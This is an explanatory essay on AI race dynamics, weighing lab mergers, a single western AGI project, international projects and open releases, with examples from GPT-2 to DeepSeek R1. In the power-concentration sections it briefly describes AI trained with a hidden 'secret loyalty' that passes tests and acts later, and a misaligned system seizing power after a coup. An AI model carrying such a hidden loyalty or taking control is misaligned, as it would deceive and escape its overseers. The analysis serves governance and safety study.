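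Merging two labs probably leaves the merged company with more chips than either lab had, but the industry with fewer than if both had kept raising money. Over a short period, labs compete for a nearly fixed supply, because suppliers can make only so many advanced chips in a year. Over several years, a new lab can attract money that would otherwise have gone outside AI, and suppliers can build more factories.

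Another argument for consolidation is that safety researchers would not have to repeat work that a rival had kept secret. In Gan's model, tripling the computing power for safety research makes a lab learn only about 37% faster. If pooled computing power had the same returns, three labs that merged would gain roughly that much. They could get much of the same benefit by staying separate and publishing their safety findings, so a merger adds less when the labs already share more.

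Competition might increase spending on safety if safety helps sell products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build products on another company's AI. Competition makes these firms invest more in safety than would maximize their joint profits, although it also leaves them with less money to invest. This applies most to faults that customers would notice, such as a medical chatbot giving bad advice. Customers can't easily tell whether a lab took an extra two months to check its next model for hidden goals.

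There is little evidence on this question from the AI industry itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that theory and studies of other industries suggest firms in highly competitive markets tend to underinvest in safety when fixed costs are high, serving another customer is cheap, and products become more valuable as more people use them. All three conditions fit AI reasonably well, but the report also notes that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

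The models' most consistent result is that removing the last competitor reduces the pressure to race, but this is also the hardest step to take. An American government could merge every American frontier lab into one, and the merged lab would still have a Chinese rival several months behind it. Gan's calculation for two evenly matched labs would put the risk at 53%, not 6%, and Polborn's would make two the most dangerous number of labs. The risk would be lower than these results imply if combining the American labs' staff and chips lengthened the merged lab's lead, and higher if China responded to the merger by speeding up.

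## What risks would a single dominant project bring?

The race models describe how rivalry affects safety, but most leave out what a project could do to everyone else once it had no rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, for example, the race ends without a disaster if the winner's AI works as intended, whatever the winner's goals are.

Discussions of this danger usually concern a plan to *centralise* western AI development by merging the projects that are trying to build AGI or closing all but the leading one. Nearly all of them are American, so the American government would have to be involved. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, examines how centralising would affect the race with China, the concentration of power and security against theft in a rough note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It thinks nobody should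 be confident that centralising would be good, and its tentative best guess is that it would do more harm than good because of the power it would concentrate.

### Would one project slow the race with China?

Merging the American labs would end most of the racing between them. Forethought thinks the gain might be modest, because regulation could also slow separate labs and because teams inside one project can still compete with each other. A merger would also end some useful competition, since rival labs have a reason to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible.

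A single project could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. The argument for centralising is that pooling chips would lengthen the lead, and the United States could later use part of that extra time for safety work. If three equally large labs merged and put all their chips into one model, they would have three times the computing power of each lab alone. If computing power across the industry grows fivefold a year, that increase is equivalent to about eight months of growth.

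But China could merge its labs too. If that worked equally well, the American lead would stay the same and both countries would reach dangerous systems sooner. Forethought also expects a merged project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive. If the merger held up research for eight months, the delay would cancel the gain from the extra chips. China might also try to slow the project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

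Even with a longer lead, a government that took over its AI industry to beat China would struggle to justify pausing the project for six months.

China's response to a dominant American project would depend partly on whether China is already racing to build superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find little sign that it is trying to get there first. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race was constructed almost entirely by American actors. If he is right, a large American project meant to beat China could prompt it to start racing. In 2024, a commission that reports to Congress on relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI.

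China's public statements are weak evidence of what its government might do in secret, but Americans have misjudged rivals before. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their work less cautious. To avoid repeating this, the paper proposes separating the people who track China's progress from those who build AGI, since the builders could use exaggerated reports to justify going faster.

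China could also respond with force. Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. But they add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that a nuclear power would hesitate to attack another over research that looked harmless. A national AGI project would probably look more threatening than several companies selling chatbots, which counts against centralising even if war remains unlikely.

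### How would one project concentrate power?

A merged project would have more chips, money and staff than any one lab has now, and fewer people outside it could check what it did. When a lab claims today that its new model is safe, engineers at other labs can often recognise a bad argument because they have similar models. After a merger, most people with that expertise would work for the same employer. An engineer who objected to something would also have more reason to keep quiet, because she could no longer move to another lab and would have to give up frontier research if she left.

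Customers would lose their alternatives too. Competing labs have to sell good models soon and at a reasonable price, whereas a sole project could keep its best systems for itself. Forethought thinks this would greatly weaken everybody else, because people may come to depend on advanced AI for most of what they want to achieve. A newspaper might use AI to investigate the government, or an opposition party might use it to plan a campaign. If the only supplier cut them off or gave them an inferior model, they could not switch to another.

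The project would also be closer to the government. Forethought expects fewer projects to mean closer ties with each, because the president's attention is limited. The project could then draw on the state's money and authority, and the state would become less independent of the project it was supposed to supervise.

At the extreme, a few people could use the project to seize power. In an ordinary coup, the plotters need help from soldiers, police officers, civil servants and technicians, and the coup fails if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their work would make those refusals matter less. A small group in control of it could run surveillance, produce propaganda, break into computer systems and perhaps operate weapons without many people's help.

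Forethought thinks a single project would make such a coup easier. Its leaders could keep privileged access to the most advanced systems, because no competitor would push them to sell that access. They could also more easily give the AI a *secret loyalty*, by training it to serve particular people while it appears to serve everyone. Such a model might pass every test and help millions of customers, and act on its secret loyalty only at a critical moment. If there were five labs, the other four would at least have engineers who knew how to look for a secret loyalty, and a commercial reason to expose one.

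Having several labs would not guarantee safety from a coup. The labs might collude, and more labs means more chief executives who might be tempted to attempt one. The protection also depends on the labs being similarly capable. A lab with a two-year lead would have many of a monopolist's opportunities even if it had four rivals.

A coup could also end with the AI in charge. Plotters who used AI because they could not rely on people would have few people to supervise it, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

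### One set of blind spots

After a merger, one group would decide what counts as safe. AI labs use similar methods, but they differ in which tests they trust, which dangers they worry about and how freely staff can argue with management. If one lab's test for dishonest models has a flaw, another lab may notice because it uses a different test. A single project would tend to settle on one approach, and new staff would learn it from the people who invented it.

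Outside replication would also become harder. Scientists usually trust a surprising result more when a separate team has reproduced it with its own equipment. No outside team could reproduce a finding about the only frontier model unless the project gave it access. Two teams within the project could check each other, but they would share data and software and answer to the same boss, who may want to go ahead.

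*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes giving each approach to safety its own team to preserve some variety, since nobody knows which approach will work. It also proposes separating the people who estimate the project's risks from those who decide what to do about them. These measures could allow work on unpopular ideas to continue for a while, although the same managers would still decide which teams got chips.

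People who have debated Forethought's paper disagree about how much centralising would hold back research. Some argue that it held back nuclear fusion, where funders backed one type of reactor, the tokamak, for about half a century and underfunded the alternatives. Others reply that the real obstacles were magnets and materials, and that funding became concentrated because fusion was hard. Neither side can show what the unbuilt reactors would have achieved. Slower progress would not necessarily be bad, since one argument for centralising AI is that a single bureaucratic project would advance capabilities more slowly.

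### Is one project easier to protect from theft?

A single project would have fewer security systems for a thief to break into, more money to spend on each, and probably access to the government's best protection. Forethought accepts that, other things being equal, this would make the project's model weights harder to steal.

A project that held all of America's best AI would be a more valuable target than any one company. Foreign governments might attack it harder and sooner, perhaps before its defences were ready. Part of the danger also depends on how many people have access. If three companies with 2,000 employees each merge and everyone keeps their access, a foreign intelligence service still has 6,000 people it could try to bribe. To reduce that risk, the project would have to restrict access to its models as well as merge the security departments.

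The government could instead help to protect several companies, or require them to meet a high security standard themselves. Forethought thinks this would work well enough, but says it is not expert in security. Critics reply that a thief needs to steal from only the worst-protected company, and that each additional company adds people who might leak secrets. This objection is most serious when the labs are similarly capable. If one lab is far ahead, a thief gains much less by stealing from the others, and the government can concentrate its help on the leader.

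The comparison also has to account for timing. If pooling chips lets a single project develop a dangerous model a year sooner, the project has a year less to build its defences. Comparing one project with several on the same date would miss this, because the single project would be guarding a more capable model.

Centralising AI development may protect models better from some thieves than from others. Forethought expects it to reduce the number of groups able to steal a model, which matters most if AI makes attack much easier than defence. Forethought is less optimistic about stopping China, which has great resources and would have an even stronger motive to steal from a national project. Nobody has measured how these effects balance, so security is at best an uncertain argument for a merger.

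### Is each extra project another chance of disaster?

Some critics think Forethought underestimates the danger of having many projects. They compare building AGI to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls may be harmless, but at least one is a misaligned AI that nobody can stop, and every project draws from the urn.

If each of *n* projects has an independent chance *p* of making a fatal mistake, the chance that at least one does so is:

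1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 5%, the total risk is 5% for one project, 14% for three and 23% for five. For three projects to be as safe as one, mutual scrutiny would have to cut each project's risk from 5% to about 1.7%. That would be hard to achieve, especially if competition also makes each project hurry.

The argument for merging the labs is weaker if they are likely to make the same mistake. Suppose a flaw in methods they all use creates a 4% risk, and each lab's own errors add a 1% risk. The total risk then rises only from 5.0% with one project to 6.9% with three. Merging the labs would not remove the shared flaw, which accounts for most of the risk, and could make it harder to find.

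The urn analogy also leaves out how many models each project builds. Each new frontier model is another draw, so one project that trains ten may take more risks than three projects that train two each. A bad draw is also fatal only if nobody can contain the misaligned system. Additional projects would provide some protection if well-behaved AI at other labs could detect and stop such a system, but they would mainly add danger if attacking turns out to be much easier than defending.

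### How Forethought reaches its verdict

Whether centralising is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely an AI takeover would be without it. Suppose that centralising would cut this risk by a fifth but add five percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Centralising would not be worthwhile if the risk of takeover started at 10%, because it would remove two points of risk and add five, but it would be if the risk started at 50%, because it would remove ten points and still add only five.

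Forethought's paper puts the risk from misalignment below 10% and says this is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who agreed with Greenblatt that the risk could reach 75% in a world with little effort on safety might accept much more concentrated power to reduce it. It also matters less who is meant to control AI if AI is very likely to escape human control, because a dictator needs AI that obeys.

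Forethought's low estimate of takeover risk is only one reason for its verdict against centralising. It also doubts that centralising would reduce that risk by much, because China would probably speed up and regulation could limit the worst racing between separate labs. Even someone who thinks takeover is likely should reject centralising if it wouldn't make takeover less likely.

Forethought says it could be wrong about this. Regulating several labs might fail, or the labs might prove impossible to secure. China might lack the chips to respond. Somebody might also design a single project with robust limits on its power. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. It also points out that both need a competent government. A government that couldn't regulate five companies would probably also struggle to run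 one huge project.

### A company, a government or several governments

A single project could also arise unplanned, if a private company pulled so far ahead that the others gave up. High costs might cause this. Suppose training a frontier model costs $50 billion and customers would spend $120 billion in total. Two companies could each take $60 billion and make a profit. Forethought uses this kind of reasoning to argue that rising costs will leave fewer projects but not necessarily just one. But competition also lowers prices. If total spending fell to $90 billion, each company would take $45 billion and lose money, and one might drop out.

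A dominant company would still face a separate government with courts, tax inspectors and an army. It would also want revenue, which would give it a reason to sell its AI widely. The danger is that the government comes to depend on the company's AI, for defence as well as office work, and becomes reluctant to enforce the law against the company's unelected leaders.

Forethought suggests limiting such a leader before this happens. The company would have to give others cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It would also have to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's *effective* computing power, which also counts improvements in training methods. If computing power alone grows fivefold a year, it takes about 17 months to grow tenfold. Effective computing power grows faster, so the permitted lead would be shorter, but probably still longer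 than the leads of recent years. Such a rule would therefore restrain a runaway leader without taking much from today's front-runner. However, more companies would hold powerful weights, which would give thieves more targets.

In a government-led project, the government would be both regulator and developer. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, it might be able to create such a project by using the Defense Production Act to control the supply of chips. The act lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Controlling chips this way could amount to a ban on frontier training elsewhere without the government taking over any company, although lawyers dispute whether the act allows it. Voters and Congress have ways to hold a government project to account that they don't have with a company, but these work only if they know what the project is doing,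 and much of its work would be secret.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a healthy lead, spend part of it on safety, and use its position to set up an international safety regime. He feared, among other things, that superintelligence could make a totalitarian government permanent. Rendall and colleagues answer that an American monopoly could also empower dictators in the United States. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires a government that cares about safety, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. That criticism concerns one administration, but a government project would pass from one president to the next, and its safeguards would have to work under all of them.

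An international project could prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), released as unfinished work, tentatively favours one over the other options that seem feasible. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* lists the main reservations: such a project would be unusual, might make worse and slower decisions, and could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. A coalition that left out China could also provoke much the same rivalry as an American project.

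The nearest precedents for an international AI monopoly are the American plans of 1946 to place atomic energy under an international authority. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on them. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI monopoly to face some of the same obstacles. They consider joint safety research more achievable, because it could succeed even if governments agreed on nothing else.

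### Who would enforce the safeguards?

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes safeguards for an American government project but does not argue that the government should start one. Most of these safeguards protect against accidents, and concentration of power is largely outside the paper's scope.

The main safeguard would be a civilian board of technical experts, set up by Congress. Before the project trained a new frontier model or began using it internally, technical staff would have to present evidence that this was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. One template is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. That board can only make recommendations, whereas the AI board could forbid the project to continue.

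Congress and the courts would have to enforce the board's authority. They could probably deal with a project director who ignored the board, but they would have more trouble with a president who left its seats empty, filled them with allies or insisted that a pause would let China win. The project might finish training the model in question before a court ruled.

The design also lets any member of the technical staff stop a training run immediately. The order would go through a designated colleague who has no contact with the model, so that the model can't talk that person out of it. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people and finally the board. Similarly, any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. The staff can enforce this safeguard themselves, without waiting for a court. But as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will be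 watching each training run, and they may understand less of what they see.

Staff who disagreed with a decision could take their case to a panel of experts anonymously through a representative. Some government agencies already have channels for dissent, but fear of retaliation has often deterred employees from using them. Existing law protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but such a danger may be hard to prove for an AI system that has not yet done harm.

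*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends preparing a plan in case people inside the project attempt a coup. The plan might include emergency shutdowns or military intervention. Such a plan could stop a group of rogue engineers. But the president commands the military, so if the president were one of the plotters, it is unclear who would give the order.

Forethought suggests limiting what a central project may do. The project would train models and test their safety, but could not sell services. It would have to share models close to the best available with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers, so customers would again have a choice of suppliers. These companies would help enforce the arrangement, because they would notice if the project cut off their supply and would have the money and lawyers to fight it.

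But the companies could not easily tell whether the project was keeping a much better model for itself. METR learned of Anthropic's unreleased models only because Anthropic gave it access. A secret loyalty in the original model might also survive in every product built on it, so customers could choose among five companies and still be using AI that served the same few people. Detecting a secret loyalty would require independent auditors with access to the training itself, and someone outside the project would need the power to stop the training if the auditors found one.

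Forethought has not seen a design for a single dominant project that it considers nearly robust enough. A rule requiring the project to share its models lasts only as long as somebody with power over the project insists on it. A company with competitors has to keep offering good models or lose customers, even if no official is paying attention.

An alternative to a single dominant project is to keep several projects and require a central body's approval before any of them trains a significantly more capable model. That body could stop a dangerous project without controlling an advanced AI system of its own. It would need to know where the large clusters of chips are and have the legal power to shut them down. A corrupt or captured body could still create a monopoly by approving one lab's models and refusing everyone else's.

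## Do open releases speed up the race and make AI less safe?

Labs could also share their work, so that no single project holds all of the best AI. Critics argue that open releases help rivals catch up, and that a leader with rivals close behind has less time for safety. There is good evidence that open releases make catching up cheaper, but much less evidence that they have led frontier labs to test their models less carefully. In the clearest cases of a lab changing its plans because of a rival's release, the rival kept the product on its own servers.

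### Three kinds of release

A lab can publish a method, launch a public product or post a model's weights, and rivals gain something different from each.

Rivals can learn how to build something from a published method, although they still need chips, data and engineers. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's large language models. OpenAI used it for its first GPT model a year later, and by the end of 2022 a successor to that model was threatening Google's search business.

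A public product shows rivals what AI can do and what customers want. They can try it and perhaps train their own models on its answers, but the company keeps the model's weights. Releasing the weights gives away more, because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model and remove its safeguards. The developer can't take the weights back if it later finds a dangerous flaw. But weights usually come without the training data or the full training method, so they help more with adapting a model than with building a better one.

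### The arms-race argument

Critics argue that a release shows what is possible and makes it cheaper for others to catch up, which brings in new competitors, shrinks the leading lab's lead and leaves it less time for safety. The early essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that DeepMind became more dangerous once it had a credible close competitor, and that OpenAI, by sharing results, made it easier to create more competitors, some of which might care less about safety.

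Suppose a lab is six months ahead, four of them because of better methods and two because of more chips. If it publishes its methods, its lead may fall to two months. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, if the rival is completely hostile and full precautions take ten months, the leader would then have time for two months of safety work instead of six. The chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 80%.

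A release shortens the lead this way only if the closest rival learns something new from it. Recent open-weight models have trailed the frontier by roughly four to eight months, so their weights are of little use to a lab that is two months behind. They may help a lab that is a year behind, which adds a competitor without immediately shortening the lead. A frontier lab that publishes its newest method is more likely to lose its lead directly.

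Secrecy might not protect the lead for long either. Researchers change employers, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. If rivals would have learned a method within two months anyway, publishing it shortens the lead by at most two months.

### Alexander's objection to OpenAI's original policy

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman told an interviewer he expected its AI to surpass human intelligence, but said it would be open source and usable by everyone. Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that this openness could let the most careless developer set the pace.

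He imagines a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage, because testing takes time. Dr. Good's best hope is that the smartest researchers join him and put him far enough ahead to finish his tests. If he publishes his designs as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download them and run them on a supercomputer while Dr. Good is still testing.

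The objection assumes a *hard takeoff*, in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it so quickly that nobody can adjust. In Alexander's example, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics by 1 February. The objection also assumes that such a system is difficult to control. If AI improves slowly and is easy to control, Alexander accepts that many developers will have similar AIs and that the main worry becomes who controls them. Openness makes the most sense in that case.

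Even then, he thought a monopoly was a much smaller danger than extinction. A government would notice and break up a company that was becoming a quarter as powerful as itself. If AI could overpower the government before anyone noticed, that would be a hard takeoff, and releasing the research openly would be reckless.

AI has improved more gradually since 2015 than in Alexander's example, and several labs have stayed within months of one another. That favours openness so far, but it is weak evidence about the takeoff period, when progress could be much faster. Alexander's confidence in governments is also harder to share if a government might come to depend on the dominant lab's AI.

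Bill Hibbard replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He wanted overwhelming public opposition to secret, large-scale AI projects, and he expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing resources. If so, Dr. Amoral can't be just anyone with an internet connection. Frontier training has become far too expensive for individuals. But running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one, so Hibbard's reply defends publishing methods better than it defends releasing weights.

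### Less open as AI gets closer

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, raised the same concern privately. In an email to Musk on 2 January 2016, included in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), he wrote that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" and linked to Alexander's essay.

Sutskever was replying to this email when he advised that OpenAI should become less open over time. He accepted that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous developer with a lot of hardware. He still called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes" (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI (2024) published part of the exchange, including Musk's answer, "Yup", in response to Musk's lawsuit.

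OpenAI's early openness therefore also helped it compete. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a new lab that let them publish could attract people from a richer rival. A lab gets this benefit whether or not openness is good for the world, and may value it less once it has hired the staff and has something worth keeping secret.

### Bostrom's analysis

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, examines how openness would affect the long-term risks of AI. Bostrom expected openness to speed up AI research somewhat, but was more concerned that it would bring competitors closer together near the end of the race. Labs that have the same algorithms differ mainly in their chips and data.

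Suppose a lab has finished an AI except for its controls, which will take six more months to design, install and test. If rivals are only weeks behind, the lab would have to give up either its lead or the controls. A lead also matters if making the AI safe makes it perform worse. A lab with a long lead could use a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, at least until it found a better method, but a lab in a close race probably could not.

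Having more competitors also raises the chance that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. Bostrom adds that a larger group would find it harder to agree to hold back.

Bostrom reached different verdicts on different kinds of openness:

| What a lab shares | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Safety techniques and analysis of risks | Clearly good, if it reveals little else |
| Goals and governance | Generally good, because it can build trust between competitors |
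| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed: it helps society prepare, but may intensify the race |
| Science and source code | Probably good in the near term, but dangerous if it tightens the final race |

The last verdict depends on when a lab publishes. Methods that a lab publishes decades before advanced AI would probably have spread by then even if the lab had kept them secret. A lab could therefore start open and close later, as OpenAI did. But Bostrom points out that this option undermines one of the main reasons for openness. If a lab can stop sharing whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

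Bostrom thinks a binding commitment to share could make a race safer because labs would care less about losing, as with the promise to donate profits that Bova and colleagues studied. That might make up for some of the lead that the leading lab had given away.

In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described a dispute within the AI safety community about how open labs should be. She wrote that many people in the community also feared concentrating the power to create AGI and set its values. She treated openness as several separate choices, as Bostrom had.

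### GPT-2 and the limits of holding back

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent text. It published a paper on the model but released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared people would use the larger ones to produce fake news and spam. It released the next two versions in May and August and the largest in November.

By August, two computer science graduates from Brown University had trained and posted their own copy of the largest version, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had withheld the weights, but the published method was enough for them to reproduce the model within six months. Withholding the weights therefore did little to delay misuse, at least by people who could pay for the training themselves.

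In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This case supports the claim that publishing a method makes a model cheap to copy. It doesn't show that GPT-2 led anyone to spend less time on safety, and the copy came from people who wanted to reproduce the model, not from a lab trying to overtake OpenAI.

### ChatGPT and Google

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Rivals could use it but could not download its model. Google already had a comparable system, LaMDA, which it had announced in 2021 but had been slow to offer to the public, partly because of concerns about safety and its reputation.

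The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023, it described an internal presentation with plans for more than 20 new products that year. According to the newspaper, Google also intended to speed up its reviews of whether products were fair and ethical, and to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February and opened it to some users in March.

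This is strong evidence that a release changed a rival's schedule and its attitude to risk, because the plans date from the weeks after ChatGPT came out and describe both changes. But Google had been working on LaMDA for years, so ChatGPT probably affected when and how Google released a chatbot more than whether it could build one.

The case also separates two steps in the critics' argument, giving rivals technical help and putting pressure on them to compete. OpenAI put pressure on Google by showing that people wanted a chatbot, without giving Google the means to build one. Keeping the weights and training details secret did nothing to prevent that pressure. A lab that wants to avoid provoking its rivals would have to think about its products as well as its papers.

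### Llama and the cost of catching up

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone leaked them online. In March, a Stanford team retrained the smallest model to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. The team spent less than $500 on example answers from an OpenAI model and less than $100 on computing power. In a small test, Alpaca did about as well as that OpenAI model.

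Those sums left out what Meta had spent on the original model. Alpaca also needed access to OpenAI's public product, so its low cost depended on both that product and the leaked weights. Later that year, Meta released Llama 2 for most commercial uses, and 01.AI, a Chinese start-up, based its own model on Llama's architecture. Meta's releases therefore lowered costs and helped newcomers.

They did not quickly threaten the leader. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two weeks after the leak. Anthropic, which kept its weights private, was the first lab to pass it, almost a year later. A newcomer's model can be useful to customers, or dangerous in the hands of a criminal, while still far too weak to shorten the leader's lead.

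### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model, R1, and a paper explaining how it had trained the model to reason by trial and error. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI would need fewer chips than expected. Altman called R1 impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

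This looks like a direct admission that an open release had sped up a frontier lab, but much of what followed was already under way. OpenAI had said in December that it would release o3-mini around the end of January, and it did so on 31 January. Microsoft had already announced plans to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its current financial year. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres, the day after R1's release, which was too soon for them to have arranged it in response.

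The public frontier on Epoch AI's index rose at a steady rate before and after R1. A large and lasting acceleration should have made it rise faster. However, the index would not show a small change, and it doesn't measure how carefully labs tested their models.

The technical effect on other developers is clearer, because they could study R1's reasoning, adapt its weights and try to reproduce its training method. But DeepSeek had caught up with OpenAI's o1-mini within months, even though OpenAI had kept the weights private and hidden the model's full reasoning from users. Knowing that reasoning models worked may have been enough for rivals to decide where to put their effort.

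### The open-weight leaders of 2026

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 gave developers without a frontier lab's budget capabilities that had been the best in the world five to eight months earlier. But frontier launches were already frequent, so a launch soon after Kimi K3's release is weak evidence that Kimi K3 caused it.

A better test would compare a lab's plans from before and after an open release. It would look for an earlier launch date, money moved from safety to capabilities, or a dropped test, and check whether the lab had another reason for the change. The reporting on Google in 2023 comes close to this, but it concerns a closed product. There is no known equivalent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.

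### OpenAI's own "code red"

Google's release of a new Gemini model set off a similar reaction at OpenAI, even though Google kept the model's weights private. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) reports that Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025 and moved resources away from planned products after Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 later that month, but work on that too was already partly under way. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the extra resources had helped but were not why the model came out that week. OpenAI's change in priorities is documented, but there is no comparable evidence that it cut its safety tests.

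Both code reds followed a rival's product that threatened the company's main business. A free model that trails by half a year may take some price-conscious customers, but it is less likely to make a leader fear losing first place. On this evidence, close competition matters more than openness, though openness can add to that competition.

### Have labs shortened their tests?

OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to assess OpenAI's newest models, and less than a week for o3. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

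So testing periods at OpenAI got shorter as its lead shrank. The periods aren't fully comparable, because the six months spent on GPT-4 included training it to behave better as well as testing it, and automated tests can do more in a week than people could in 2022. It is also hard to tell which rivals caused the pressure. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests pressure from a closed competitor at least as much as from Llama.

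Qi's preliminary model shows why two firms might release too early even if neither gives away its methods. Each firm's product improves with time, but the first to release keeps a larger share of the market. Suppose the gap between a product's quality and the best possible quality shrinks by 63% a year, firms discount profits by 10% a year, and the first to release keeps 60% of the market. By Qi's formulas, a monopolist would wait 29 months, until its product reached 91% of the best possible quality. A firm with a competitor would release after about nine months, at 51%, rather than risk going second.

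Qi assumes that a better product is always a safer one, so any delay makes it less harmful. That assumption fits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but a more capable AI could also be better at hacking. In Qi's model, a compulsory waiting period also backfires, because firms freeze their products earlier to keep their place in the queue. A lab that could keep fixing its AI during the wait would not have this problem.

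### How openness can help safety

Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model's internal workings and retrain it, which ordinary customers of a closed lab can't do. Open weights therefore partly address Anthropic's complaint that customers get only shallow access, although outsiders would be studying models several months behind the frontier.

Bostrom notes that outsiders who can work on making a model safer can also work on making it more capable, so openness might help both equally. But he gives two reasons why safety might gain more. Developers get quicker feedback on what their AI can do than on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety, which makes outside criticism of safety more valuable. Outsiders may also care more about safety than the developer does, because they don't share in its profits.

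Openness could also make AI less safe. Safety researchers already publish much of their work, so a general move to openness would help capability research more than safety research. And if many developers build on the same open code, they may all inherit the same flaw. Publishing safety findings while withholding capability findings would avoid some of these problems, but many methods advance both safety and capabilities.

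Open releases also limit concentrated power by giving people an alternative if a dominant lab refuses to serve them. This protection weakens if the open models are far behind when people need them. Bostrom adds that sharing algorithms would shift influence towards whoever owns the most chips. But if chips are plentiful and the last obstacle is one new idea, openness could help a small group take the lead, because the group would only have to add that idea to what everyone else had published.

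### Why complete publication could slow the race

Gan reaches almost the opposite conclusion from the critics. He supposes that every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings, so they all share one frontier. In his model of the takeoff period, the labs then choose to go as slowly as they would under a common rule.

In the first step of the proof, a lab that does more research moves the shared frontier for everyone, so no lab can get ahead. With three labs, each has a one-in-three chance of the commercial prize whatever it does. A lab can no longer take the prize from its rivals by working faster, which removes the largest reason to race.

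The second step concerns the danger. Normally, each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates. When the labs share a frontier, a lab that speeds it up brings everyone's profits forward and increases everyone's danger in the same proportion. Let *z* be the labs' average research effort and *N* the number of labs. The frontier's arrival time *T* and the total hazard *H* both depend on *z*, and one lab's extra effort changes *z* by only 1/*N* as much. A lab therefore gains:

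(1/*N*) × (value of arriving sooner − extra hazard)

The fraction 1/*N* multiplies both parts, so it doesn't affect where they balance. Each lab stops speeding up when one more month of delay would reduce the hazard by exactly the lab's monthly discount rate, which is 0.25% in Gan's example. Maximising the three labs' joint payoff would give the same stopping point.

Gan's standard values show how much each step contributes:

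| Arrangement for three labs | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private findings, speed improves the chance of the prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Private findings, the prize is a lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Complete and immediate publication | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Most of the improvement comes from making speed useless for winning the prize. The risks still depend on the assumed 75% at full speed.

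Bostrom describes a similar effect in his discussion of economics. If a rule made every developer share its ideas, firms would earn less from inventing something first and might spend less on research, which would slow innovation. Economists usually count slower innovation as a drawback of openness, but in Gan's takeoff period it makes the labs safer.

### How real releases fall short

Gan gives three reasons why actual releases don't work this way. The first is delay, which restores some of the reward for racing. A lab that publishes its findings three months late can stay up to three months ahead. By Gan's formula for the prize, a three-month head start over two equally advanced rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to about 39%, and a six-month head start raises it to 44%.

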